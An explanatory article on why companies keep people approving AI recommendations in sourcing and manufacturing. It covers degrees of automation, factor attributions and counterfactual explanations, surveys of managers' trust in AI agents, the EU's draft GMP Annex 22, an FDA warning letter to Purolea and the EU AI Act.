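# Why companies keep humans in the loop for sourcing and manufacturing decisions, and how they show which factors drive a model's advice

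## The decisions, the degrees of automation and what a factor explanation is

Companies that make or sell physical goods use software to forecast demand, rank suppliers, plan production and propose machine settings. Often this software is a *decision support system*, which means that it only recommends and a buyer, planner or engineer decides. A company has a *human in the loop* when a recommendation takes effect only after a person approves or changes it. Many of these systems also show the person which inputs affected the recommendation, such as a supplier's recent lateness or an oven temperature. These inputs are called *factors* (model builders usually say "features").

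Companies that keep a human in the loop also tend to show which factors drive the model's advice, because the person who decides also takes the blame. According to *Opening the "Black Box"* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2023), a human planner still runs supply chain planning in most companies and answers for empty shelves and late deliveries. Managers are unlikely to accept "the AI decided" as an excuse, so the planner wants reasons for taking or refusing the advice. How much a list of factors helps depends on the decision, how much the software does alone, and which question the list answers.

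### Frequent decisions and rare ones

The Microsoft paper *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) sorts supply chain decisions by time-scale into network design (where to put factories), planning (what to procure) and execution (how to move the goods). For human review, how often a decision recurs and how much it costs to undo matter more than its time-scale.

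Companies place replenishment orders, which refill stock, and set machine schedules, which put jobs in sequence, daily or weekly. A planner who orders too much one Monday can order less the next, and results accumulate quickly enough to show whether the model works well. Companies seldom choose a new supplier, move production to another plant or change a process recipe (the temperatures, pressures and times that turn material into product). These decisions tie up money in tooling, contracts and testing, and a company has to spend again to reverse them.

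Wyrembek, Baryannis and Brintrup (2024), in *What if?*, studied 77,526 orders that three warehouses of a maritime engineering business placed with 268 suppliers, for delivery between 2015 and 2022. That is nearly 10,000 orders a year, and about 289 per supplier.

This division is only a rough guide, because some routine decisions are hard to reverse, such as ordering a part that fits only one product and takes three months to arrive. Still, it matches where specialists expect automation to go. In the joint statement *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 42 researchers and practitioners expect software that learns ordering policies by trial and error to take over stable, repetitive replenishment. They would leave exceptions and strategic trade-offs to planners.

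### From forecast to decision

In most systems, a model forecasts something uncertain, and an *optimiser* (software that searches for the best plan under stated goals and constraints) turns the forecast into a plan. The system then recommends the plan, and a person decides.

Ford's parts supply provides an example of the forecasting step. In *Forecasting Automotive Supply Chain Shortfalls with Heterogeneous Time Series*, Do, Li and Pan (2024) built a deep-learning model that forecasts how long until a part misses its production date at an assembly plant. Its factors include how many days in a row a supplier has failed to ship what Ford requested, the supplier's weekly capacity, and how many days of production the stock on site will cover. In checks at five North American plants, 85% of the shortfalls the model predicted did occur, and it predicted 80% of all shortfalls.

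Li and colleagues give the example of a coffee company with three bean suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. The optimiser picks the quantities that minimise the total cost of beans, roasting and shipping, within each supplier's capacity, while meeting each shop's demand. It considers nothing else, which often causes trouble. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models. One, with more than a decade of experience, estimated that "99% of the time" the first version lacked something the customer cared about. The customer would see the plan, object that it was impossible, and only then mention the rule that made it so. Several others showed draft plans to the people the plans would affect, to find out about such rules.

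An invented example will serve from here on. A pump maker needs 1,000 castings. A model puts the chance that supplier A's next order arrives late at 28%, against an average of 10% for all orders. Supplier A charges $40 a casting. Supplier B charges $46, and the model gives it a 5% chance of lateness. A late delivery would stop the assembly line, at a cost of $30,000. The optimiser compares expected costs:

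- Supplier A: $40,000 + 0.28 × $30,000 = $48,400
- Supplier B: $46,000 + 0.05 × $30,000 = $47,500

It recommends B, by a margin of $900, and the recommendation goes to the buyer.

Suppose the buyer has heard that supplier A started up a second furnace last week. This is *private information*, meaning something relevant that the person knows but the model's data do not contain. If the buyer then orders from A against the model's recommendation, that is an *override*, the replacement of the recommended action with another. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations that people follow. High adherence may be good or bad, because it falls when people show *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a model's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, but rises when they show *over-reliance*, following advice they could have known was wrong. To tell a good override from a bad one, a company has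 to look at what happened afterwards, or at what the buyer could have known at the time.

### Degrees of automation

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found three meanings among technology companies: AI that assists a person, AI that hands over to a person at key moments, and AI whose finished work a person checks. Distinguishing five degrees of automation makes the differences clearer.

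| Degree | What the software does | What the person does | At the pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends | Decides and carries out the decision | The buyer reads "supplier B" and writes the order |
| Approval of each action | Prepares every action, then waits | Approves, changes or refuses each one | The order to B is ready and leaves when the buyer confirms it |
| Approval of exceptions | Acts alone inside set limits | Decides the cases outside the limits | Orders below $10,000 go out; this one waits for the buyer |
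| Supervision | Acts alone | Watches and can intervene | The order goes out and the buyer can cancel it |
| Full automation | Acts alone | Takes no part in single decisions | The order goes out and nobody looks at it |

A human is in the loop when the software only gives advice or when a person must approve each action. Under supervision, there is a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under approval of exceptions, a person is in the loop for large or unusual orders and the software handles the rest on its own. How much control people keep then depends largely on where the company sets the limit.

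*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, drawn up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The level can differ between functions, so the pump maker can automate its lateness forecast completely and still have the buyer approve every order. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the human work that remains. A buyer who used to compare suppliers now judges a machine's comparison, which takes a different skill.

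The newest scales concern the *AI agent*, a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and takes actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver gives consent in specified risky situations, which is the same as approval of exceptions, and an observer monitors the agent, much as in supervision. The first three roles describe who directs a long task, so they fit a single purchase order less well.

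Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A company can make a very capable agent ask before each step and let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow job, so an approval step is weak evidence about how good the company's software is. The company may distrust the model, or it may want a named person to answer for the order.

### Three questions behind one "why"

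When a buyer asks why the software recommended supplier B, the answer may explain what moved the prediction, why the optimiser chose this plan, or what would change the real outcome. A correct answer to any one of these questions can still leave the buyer misinformed about the other two.

Most factor displays explain the prediction. At the pump maker, the screen might start from the average of 10%, add 11 points for supplier A's recent lateness and 9 for the size of the order, and subtract 2 because A has spare capacity, for a total of 28%. This is a *factor attribution*, which divides one prediction into amounts credited to each factor. A common way to set the amounts is the *Shapley value*, a factor's average contribution to the prediction over every sequence in which the factors can be added. The Ford team used SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, to explain individual forecasts.

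Commercial planning software has the same layout. Anaplan, a planning-software company, gives the example of a January 2026 forecast for an air conditioner. The baseline is 14,512. The long-term trend adds 27,793, a related data series 18,173, recent demand 9,730, the season 8,033 and the minimum temperature 418, while a declining trend subtracts 533. These amounts sum exactly to the forecast of 78,126. But the related series, the second-largest item, appears on the screen only as the code 220000000002, so a planner who does not know what the code stands for learns very little from that item.

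*Factor importance*, by contrast, ranks how much each factor matters to a model over many cases. Anaplan computes it by averaging the size of a factor's effect on the forecast across periods, ignoring whether the effect was up or down. According to its documentation, a top-ranked factor may therefore have little net effect if it raises the forecast about as often as it lowers it. SAP's demand-planning release 2602 also displays an importance score, which is 0.441 for calendar events in one example. Such scores help a planner see which factors a model generally relies on, but they cannot explain why next week's forecast is high.

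Neither display explains why the optimiser chose B. That choice depends on the 28%, but also on the two prices, B's own lateness risk and the cost of a stopped line, none of which appears among the 11, the 9 and the 2. A more useful answer is that the optimiser would have picked A if A's chance of lateness had been below 25%. At exactly 25% the two suppliers tie at $47,500. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) studies answers of this form. It defines a weak counterfactual explanation as a change in the inputs after which at least one of the best plans has the property the person asked about. The best such explanation makes the smallest change. In the paper's example, a district without a health centre would have got one if its population had been 10% higher. Finding the smallest change is easy with two suppliers,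 but with many whole-number decisions it belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder than the planning problem itself, so the paper uses a fast approximation.

Because of the threshold, a small change in the forecast can change the plan. Forecasts of 24% and 26% are nearly the same, but they lead to orders with different firms. Cohen and colleagues point to this effect when they argue that more accurate predictions do not always bring proportionally better decisions.

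Other explanations of a plan start from its constraints. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) presents a software library that reports which constraints limit a plan, the marginal value of loosening each one, and how the plan changes if one is removed. In the coffee company, a supplier's capacity is such a constraint when all of it is in use, and its marginal value is the saving from one more unit of beans. These figures also need care, because Fellahi found that different solvers, given the same problem, may return an error, a meaningless zero or conflicting values. The library therefore withholds any number it cannot justify.

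Li and colleagues built a system that lets planners ask about an optimiser's plan in ordinary English. If a planner asks what would happen without shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2, a language model translates the question into an extra constraint in code, the optimiser makes a new plan under that constraint, and the language model describes the new plan and its cost in words. In 2023, the system using GPT-4 answered an average of 93% of test questions correctly across five scenarios.

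Changing a factor in the display may lower the forecast risk without making the castings arrive on time. The display attributes 9 points to order size, so the buyer might consider splitting the order in two, and the model would then forecast a lower risk. But if the company's large orders have mostly been for new pump designs, the delays may have come from the new moulds those designs need, which A takes a long time to make. Both half-orders would then have to wait for the same mould.

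Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers of a subscription service in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* to show why a predictive model's factors should not be read as causes. Their model learned that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This pattern helps prediction because people who need the product use it heavily, so they run into more bugs and report them. But it is a misleading guide to action. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they knew that reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and that running into one lowers it. The model also linked larger discounts to fewer renewals, although the true effect was small and positive, because sales staff gave the largest discounts to the least interested customers.

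Wyrembek and colleagues make the same point about delivery. When a model predicts a delay without explaining it, the planner has to guess the cause and so reacts after the event. They use a method called double machine learning to try to estimate what an intervention would do. One model predicts the intervention from the other recorded factors, another predicts the outcome from those same factors, and a last step tests whether the parts the two models failed to predict are correlated. The result still depends on assumptions about what causes what. The company's practitioners drew a diagram in which a supplier's work for several warehouses affected delay, but one automatic search of the same records found no link between that factor and anything that affects delay.

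The method can also correct only for what the records contain. If the pump maker never recorded which orders needed new moulds, no analysis of its old orders will separate the effect of a new mould from the effect of order size. The company could instead split some large orders, picked at random, and compare their arrival dates with those of the large orders it didn't split.

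## What companies say in surveys about letting AI decide

In a January 2026 survey of 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains, 54% preferred AI to make recommendations and humans to make the final decisions, while 10% would trust AI to make supply chain decisions fully independently. The polling firm Researchscape ran the survey for RELEX Solutions, which sells planning software to retailers and manufacturers and published the results in *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions as Volatility Persists* (2026). If both figures come from the same question, the other 36% wanted something else, which could range from having people approve exceptions to using no AI at all.

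In the same survey, 67% said their confidence in using AI for supply chain decisions had risen over the year. Evidently managers can trust AI forecasts more without wanting AI to place the orders. Views on who should decide also vary a little by country. In the United Kingdom, Germany and France, 53% wanted humans to finalise decisions and 15% would trust AI to make them independently (Briggs, 2026, *RELEX report*). RELEX weighted the overall results by each country's GDP, which corrects for the balance between countries but not for which managers chose to answer a survey about AI.

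It is unclear what the 10% agreed to, because RELEX has since described the figure in two other ways. In June 2026, RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) described the 10% first as those who trust AI with critical decisions without human review, and later as those comfortable letting AI make some decisions alone. A manager who lets software reorder screws but not choose a supplier might fit the second description but not the first. The article also calls human approval a "middle step" toward automation, from which RELEX expects the real returns. RELEX sells that automation, so it has an interest in the prediction, but it has little to gain from finding that only a tenth of its market wants the product to run alone.

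What companies permit AI to do is better evidence than what managers say they prefer. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) draws on a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let AI agents retrieve information but not act on it. Another 5% of retailers let agents act with human approval, and the other 15% of construction firms gave them no access. No company fully allowed autonomous action. The wholesalers still used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked.

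The sample is only 60 firms, and the percentages fit groups of about 20, where one retailer is 5%, so the differences between industries mean little. The zero is more informative, but even if the 60 were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 5%. PYMNTS also writes at one point that wholesalers "would grant" look-up access only, so it is unclear whether the executives described their current rules or what they wanted.

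Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* asked about trust in agents for core processes. In July 2025 this research unit surveyed 603 members of the magazine's audience who help make technology decisions, all at organisations that had at least considered AI agents. The sponsor was Workato, which sells software for connecting agents to company systems. Asked which statement best described their organisation's current level of trust, respondents answered as follows:

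- 6% fully trusted agents to handle core processes from end to end by themselves. The question gave "source-to-pay" as an example, which runs from finding a supplier to paying it.
- 43% trusted them with limited or routine operational tasks only.
- 39% trusted them for supervised uses or for complex processes outside the core.
- 8% did not trust them for business operations, and 4% did not know.

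The 6% is close to RELEX's 10%, but the two are hard to compare. No answer option fit respondents who would let an agent run purchasing up to the final signature, so they probably chose the third. Manufacturers made up less than 8% of the sample, and the survey is almost a year and a half old, which is a long time for this technology.

For *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on planning systems, surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in the last quarter of 2025 (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026). BCG asked about results instead of trust, specifically which uses of technology had delivered the most value. Dashboards and reporting came first with 74%, and agents and generative AI came last with 7%. Most of these leaders therefore had little good experience of agents to draw on when deciding whether to delegate, which may explain their caution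 more than any settled view of what people do better.

### Routine and strategic decisions

Managers are more willing to delegate small, repeated decisions, as far as the surveys allow a comparison. The clearest sign is that 43% trusted agents with routine tasks only, while 6% trusted them with core processes. However, the question doesn't separate a process's importance from its length. Source-to-pay has many steps, many of them routine, and respondents may have hesitated more because of its length than its importance.

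At a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, Pia Orup Lund, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, said that only "simple, explainable and accepted" planning decisions suit autonomy, and that complicated optimisation still needs human judgement. By this standard, explanation is a condition for removing the person from a decision as well as an aid to the person who stays. In the same talk, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate planning will make 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. It also predicted that by 2029 autonomous systems will handle enough routine decisions to move 60% of planner roles from operations to oversight. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since most of the decisions planners make are presumably routine. Both are analysts' judgements, not survey results.

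KPMG's *CSCOs embrace a multiagent future* describes conversations with chief supply chain officers but doesn't give the number who held each view. KPMG concludes that people should keep handling strategic negotiations, supplier relationships and complex exceptions. Results so far in technology procurement follow a similar pattern. BCG surveyed more than 200 buyers and executives in 2026 and found that internal operational benefits tend to appear earlier than commercial benefits with suppliers. When an agent sorts internal requests badly, the mistake can go unnoticed outside the company, but a clumsy message to a supplier may hurt the company in the next negotiation.

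Few companies have fully defined when AI may act on its own and when a human must approve. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey from March and April 2026 of 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 18% had done so, the lowest figure among the seven preparations for AI that Gartner asked about; 23% had fully redesigned their core processes. The pump maker's rule that orders above $10,000 wait for the buyer is one such definition. Most companies apparently have no rule this exact for their AI, or have only part of one.

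This makes the preference figures harder to interpret. Many of the 54% of leaders who say that humans should finalise decisions may be describing a habit, with no rule about which decisions it covers. Gartner also found that well-prepared organisations were nearly three times as likely to get high value from AI (36% against 13%), and it treats preparation as the cause. But procurement chiefs who are pleased with their results may describe their preparation more favourably, and Gartner sells advice on how to prepare.

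### The reasons managers give

Surveys cover only some of the reasons companies are cautious about letting AI decide. Most of the available percentages come from questions about obstacles to adopting AI, which isn't quite the same as asking why a person keeps the final say. For instance, a company worried about privacy may refuse to give an agent any of its data, and a human approval step would do little to reassure it.

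The largest figure comes from a survey by Coupa, which sells purchasing software. According to Procurement Magazine's (2026) summary, 77% of organisations cited data quality and system integration as the primary barriers to real results. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services let respondents pick at most three of 16 listed challenges, which lowers each percentage. The table lists these figures alongside reasons that consultants report without numbers.

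| Reason for caution | How often managers name it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 77%, together with system integration | Procurement Magazine, on Coupa's survey |
| Security and privacy | 31% | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services |
| Quality of the data that agents put out | 23% | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services |
| Processes not ready for automation | 22% | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services |
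| Limits of the technology infrastructure | 22% | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services |
| Regulation and governance | On the list, but behind the four answers above | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services |
| Opacity | One of four barriers that leaders "consistently cite"; no percentage | Garro and colleagues |
| Accountability | Humans stay accountable for complex trade-offs; no percentage | Garro and colleagues |
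| Cost of error | Humans keep high-impact decisions; no percentage | Garro and colleagues |
| Supplier relationships | Raised as work for people; no percentage | KPMG |
| Loss of human skill | Raised as a risk; no percentage | KPMG |

The reasons with figures in the table are largely technical, and the survey sponsors sell remedies for several of them. Workato connects company systems, and Coupa offers the kind of unified platform that 80% of companies in its own survey favoured over building AI themselves. The table has no figures for accountability or the consequences of error, which are more obvious reasons to make a person responsible for an order. It therefore cannot show that managers care more about data than about blame, because it may only reflect what the vendors thought to ask.

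Data quality is probably a real obstacle, because people with different interests bring it up. Garro and colleagues list it first among four barriers, and KPMG's supply chain chiefs describe it as a precondition for AI to work. One KPMG partner said that 18 or 24 months earlier the firm would have told clients not to worry about structured data, but that it now advises the opposite. Conditions are improving, though. The UK SCALE Centre's *Supply Chain Futures Report 2026* (2026), a university survey of 201 European manufacturers, found 2% at the lowest levels of digital maturity, down from 15% in 2018, and 72% at levels 2 and 3. Human review should shrink as records get better if poor data is the main reason for it, but not if the main reason is that somebody has to answer for the result.

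The surveys raise the problem of opacity, which factor displays are meant to address. Garro and colleagues write that planners hesitate to rely on recommendations they cannot interpret or reconcile with what they know of the business. They describe a consumer goods company that responded by showing how much the weather, promotions and competitors' actions each contributed to a forecast, so that planners and executives could judge whether a plan was defensible. Forecast accuracy, service and inventory all improved. But the company had also automated routine forecast adjustments and begun continuously comparing its forecasts with actual sales, so it is unclear how much the display contributed.

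Doubts about the return on AI may also slow delegation, since a company that cannot tell whether the advice pays has a fair reason to keep checking it. Gartner's *Majority of Chief Supply Chain Officers Unclear on AI Investment Returns* (2026) found that 55% of chief supply chain officers were unclear about their return on AI, although AI now accounts for 67% of supply chain digital investment.

Another worry is whether reviewers have the skill to judge AI output. KPMG's chiefs feared that teams would accept it without understanding the business behind it. Hiring plans could make this worse. Gartner's *55% of Supply Chain Leaders Expect Agentic AI to Reduce Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports a survey of 509 leaders from July to October 2025, in which 86% agreed that adopting AI agents will require new ways of developing future talent. Planners have usually learned to spot a bad plan by making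 plans, so a company that hires fewer juniors now may have nobody qualified to approve AI's plans in ten years.

### What counts as use, as AI and as autonomy

Surveys of procurement leaders differ widely on how far AI agents have spread. ORO Labs, which sells procurement software, surveyed more than 200 procurement executives at companies with over $500 million in revenue and found that 73% had begun deploying AI agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A year later, ORO Labs co-sponsored Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026), based on a survey of 311 procurement leaders. According to ORO Labs' summary (2026), 22% were actively deploying AI of any kind, 35% were piloting it and 32% were exploring it. In May 2026, Gartner said that only a small minority of procurement functions were actively pursuing agentic AI.

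"Begun deploying" in the first survey probably included trials that the second counted as pilots, since procurement departments are unlikely to have dropped their agents between the two. Gartner also uses "agentic AI" only for systems of several agents that run a whole workflow, and "agent" for software with a bounded task. A company with one chatbot that answers questions about invoices could correctly be counted in the 73% but in neither of the smaller groups.

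The term "AI" is just as vague. In RELEX's survey, 15% of respondents had no plans to adopt AI in their supply chains, but RELEX suspects that some of them already use it. It argues that people tend to think of chatbots, and that many do not know its own planning software has relied on a specialised form of AI for 20 years. This is a vendor's guess, but it is plausible, and it affects how to interpret the headline figure. Some of the leaders who want humans to finalise AI's recommendations may have been thinking of a language model, while an older program was placing their replenishment orders without human review.

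Loose wording also makes expectations look bolder than they are. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their AI agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, but the full wording includes human oversight, which puts a human on the loop. In the same survey, 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. A leader can consistently hold both opinions, since "working with" an agent may mean approving each order or reading a weekly summary.

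Survey answers can also change quickly. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% let agents make certain changes to live software on the strength of automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A real shift that large in one month would be surprising, so part of the fall may come from different people answering. "Production" in these surveys means running software, not a factory, so the results are weak evidence about decisions on castings. Even the August figure is far higher than RELEX's 10%, partly because it includes organisations still preparing to allow such changes and leaves out companies without agents. Software teams can also often undo a change within minutes by restoring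 the previous version, which is impossible with 1,000 finished castings.

The people who answer may not know the daily practice well, either. In Coupa's survey, 5% of executive decision-makers used AI every day, compared with 57% of their technical teams. An executive can report that humans make the final decision because the procedure requires it. The survey answer would then be the same whether buyers call the supplier to check each recommendation or confirm 200 orders in a morning without opening any.

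## What law and manufacturing rules require

Some companies have a person approve a model's output because a regulator requires it. A rule can require a person to make the decision, require the company to explain what the model did, or require only a record that an inspector can read later. The rules for making medicines include all three requirements. A company that buys castings for pumps faces very few such rules, and most of those concern records.

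### The EU's draft annex for medicines factories

Companies that make medicines must follow Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the rules on how to make, test and document every batch. The EU's version is a guide with numbered annexes, and a proposed Annex 22 would cover artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. The public could comment from July to October 2025.

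PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models that learn from data and are used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would clearly cover a model that examines photographs of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones. A model that forecasts how many vials to make next month probably falls outside, because a bad forecast leaves the company with the wrong number of good vials. Much production planning in medicines factories would therefore fall outside the annex.

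For critical applications, the draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they stop learning once in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. This rules out generative AI and large language models for those applications. A company could still use a language model for non-critical work, but qualified staff would always be responsible for making sure its outputs suited their purpose. This is the draft's only unconditional requirement for a human in the loop.

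The draft does not appear to require human review for every model it accepts. Clause 3.3 covers models that give input to a human operator's decision. If the company has tested such a model less because a person will check it, the company must write down the operator's responsibilities and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of this review. For a critical process with a lightly tested model, a person may have to check every output. Neither clause prohibits a fully tested model from rejecting vials by itself, and the Commission's summary refers to human review "when necessary".

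In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari writes that a company may test a model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer as part of the process. He considers the reviewer requirement harder to meet than the testing, because software tests are familiar work for most teams, while few have had to prove that a reviewer's judgements are consistent.

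One of Bhandari's clients used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of deviations (departures from the approved way of working). The quality team approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that one site's deviations were always graded medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool gave a low score, even to some events that deserved a high one. Reviewers could not have noticed this by checking one case at a time. Following other clauses of the draft might have revealed the problem, since they require the company to describe the full range of inputs the model will receive, divide them into subgroups (by site, for example) where that applies, and monitor whether new inputs still fall within the range.

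The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. If human inspectors find 96 of every 100 cracked vials, a model that finds only 94 does not meet the standard, even if it works faster. Few rules require a company to measure how well its staff perform before it automates their work. The same measurement would be just as useful for deciding whether a human reviewer adds anything.

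### Factors and confidence in the draft

Annex 22 is unusual in naming particular explanation methods. When a company tests a model for critical use, the system should record which factors contributed to a particular decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, the company should use factor attribution, such as SHAP or LIME (LIME approximates the model around one prediction with a simpler model), or a visual aid such as a heat map. Someone then has to review these factors before the company approves the test results.

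The purpose is to find models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose most of the training photographs of cracked vials came from one camera with a dark background. The model might learn to reject vials with dark backgrounds and still score well on test photographs from the same cameras. A heat map would show that it was relying on the background.

Planners see the factors when they have a decision to make. Under the draft, the people who approve the test see them before the model goes into operation, but the company does not have to show them to the operator who decides about a particular vial. The strongest explanation duty in these rules therefore supports using factor displays to check models, but it does not establish whether they improve daily decisions.

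The draft also says that, during testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each prediction where applicable. The company should set a threshold so that the model makes predictions only when suitable, and should consider having it answer "undecided" when confidence is very low. The draft does not specify who handles the undecided cases, but presumably a person would, so this is a form of approval of exceptions. It works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because the inspector never sees a defective vial that the model confidently passes.

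### What EMA reopened, and where the annex stands

Drug companies objected to the ban on language models. EMA's notes of a meeting on 4 February 2026 record about 1,300 comments on the draft and a request from industry associations to allow generative AI in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework" (EMA, 2026). The regulators took no position. In May, EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact on the product instead of by whether it is deterministic.

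There is a good case for the change, because a deterministic model can make the same dangerous mistake every time. But determinism makes testing simpler. If a model can answer the same question differently tomorrow, one correct answer is weaker evidence, and the company has to repeat the test many times to learn how often the model fails.

EMA took up the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafters. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page for the event, went well beyond the wording of the ban:

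- How could the annex accommodate models that keep learning or that give varying outputs?
- How reliably can guardrails (controls placed around a model) prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations?
- What level and form of human-in-the-loop oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and is it enough to ensure accuracy and accountability?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would suffice?

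The question about oversight reopened both the choice of technology and the role of humans, since good guardrails might justify less human review. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics on the open day. EMA had also invited academics, but the discussion leaders came mostly from the side that had asked for more flexibility.

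Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models would have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements even if the ban were lifted. A company must show that its test data played no part in training, which is hard when it does not know what text the model learned from. A language model's explanations for its answers are produced after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. A revised annex that dropped the ban but kept these requirements might therefore still exclude most uses, unless the drafters wrote different tests for language models.

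Annex 22 was still a draft at the start of December 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text, and in February the agency had expected publication by the end of the year. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress. Drug companies can prepare for its clauses but don't yet have to follow them, and the treatment of language models and human oversight could still change.

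### The FDA's letter to Purolea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cited a company for failing to review what AI produced. It sent the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. During an inspection in October 2025, the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check a product.

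FDA cited the firm for two violations. The firm had not reviewed the documents for accuracy and compliance, which is a duty of a drug maker's quality unit under 21 CFR 211.22(c). It had also distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a process reliably makes what it should, as 21 CFR 211.100 requires. When investigators pointed out the missing validation, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. This is a clear case of over-reliance, since the regulation is public.

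Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI to help it follow manufacturing rules, an authorised human from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent", however well the AI has been tested. The draft Annex 22 also requires human review of language models' outputs in non-critical work, regardless of testing. For the models it accepts in critical work, the duty to review outputs depends on how thoroughly the company has tested the model. The letter does not require an explanation of how the AI reached its output. A reviewer who knows the regulations can check a procedure against them without knowing why the agent wrote it.

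According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier AI-related letters were about whether an AI system was a medical device. The warning letter it discusses applies ordinary manufacturing rules to a company's use of AI, so FDA needed no new AI law to write it. However, a warning letter gives the agency's view of one firm's violations and is not a court ruling or a general regulation.

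Purolea is also a poor test of how well human review works, because the firm would probably have been in trouble even if people had written its documents. The investigator found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes or having its quality unit review the batch records.

In the letter, FDA also cited Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and for not adequately testing the ingredients itself. The regulation concerns evidence about the ingredients, so it would apply in the same way whether a buyer or a program had picked the supplier.

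### The AI Act and ordinary purchasing

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A human on the loop can do all of this. The article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

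Other articles of the Act require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to come with information that helps users interpret the output. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. It is unclear which technical method would satisfy these duties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) describe a persistent gap between explanation methods and legal requirements, and propose turning experts' assessments of each method into a compliance score.

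For ordinary purchasing this hardly matters, because the Act's high-risk list includes neither sourcing nor production planning. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and border control. The pump maker's lateness forecast belongs to none of them, nor does an optimiser that puts jobs in sequence on a machine. Some factory software comes closer:

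- Software that assigns tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour or personal traits is on the list, as is software that monitors and evaluates their performance. A production planner that schedules machines can cross this line if it starts scheduling people by their past speed.
- AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity is on the list too.
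- A separate rule covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment. A model that recommends an oven temperature to reduce scrap would not normally count.

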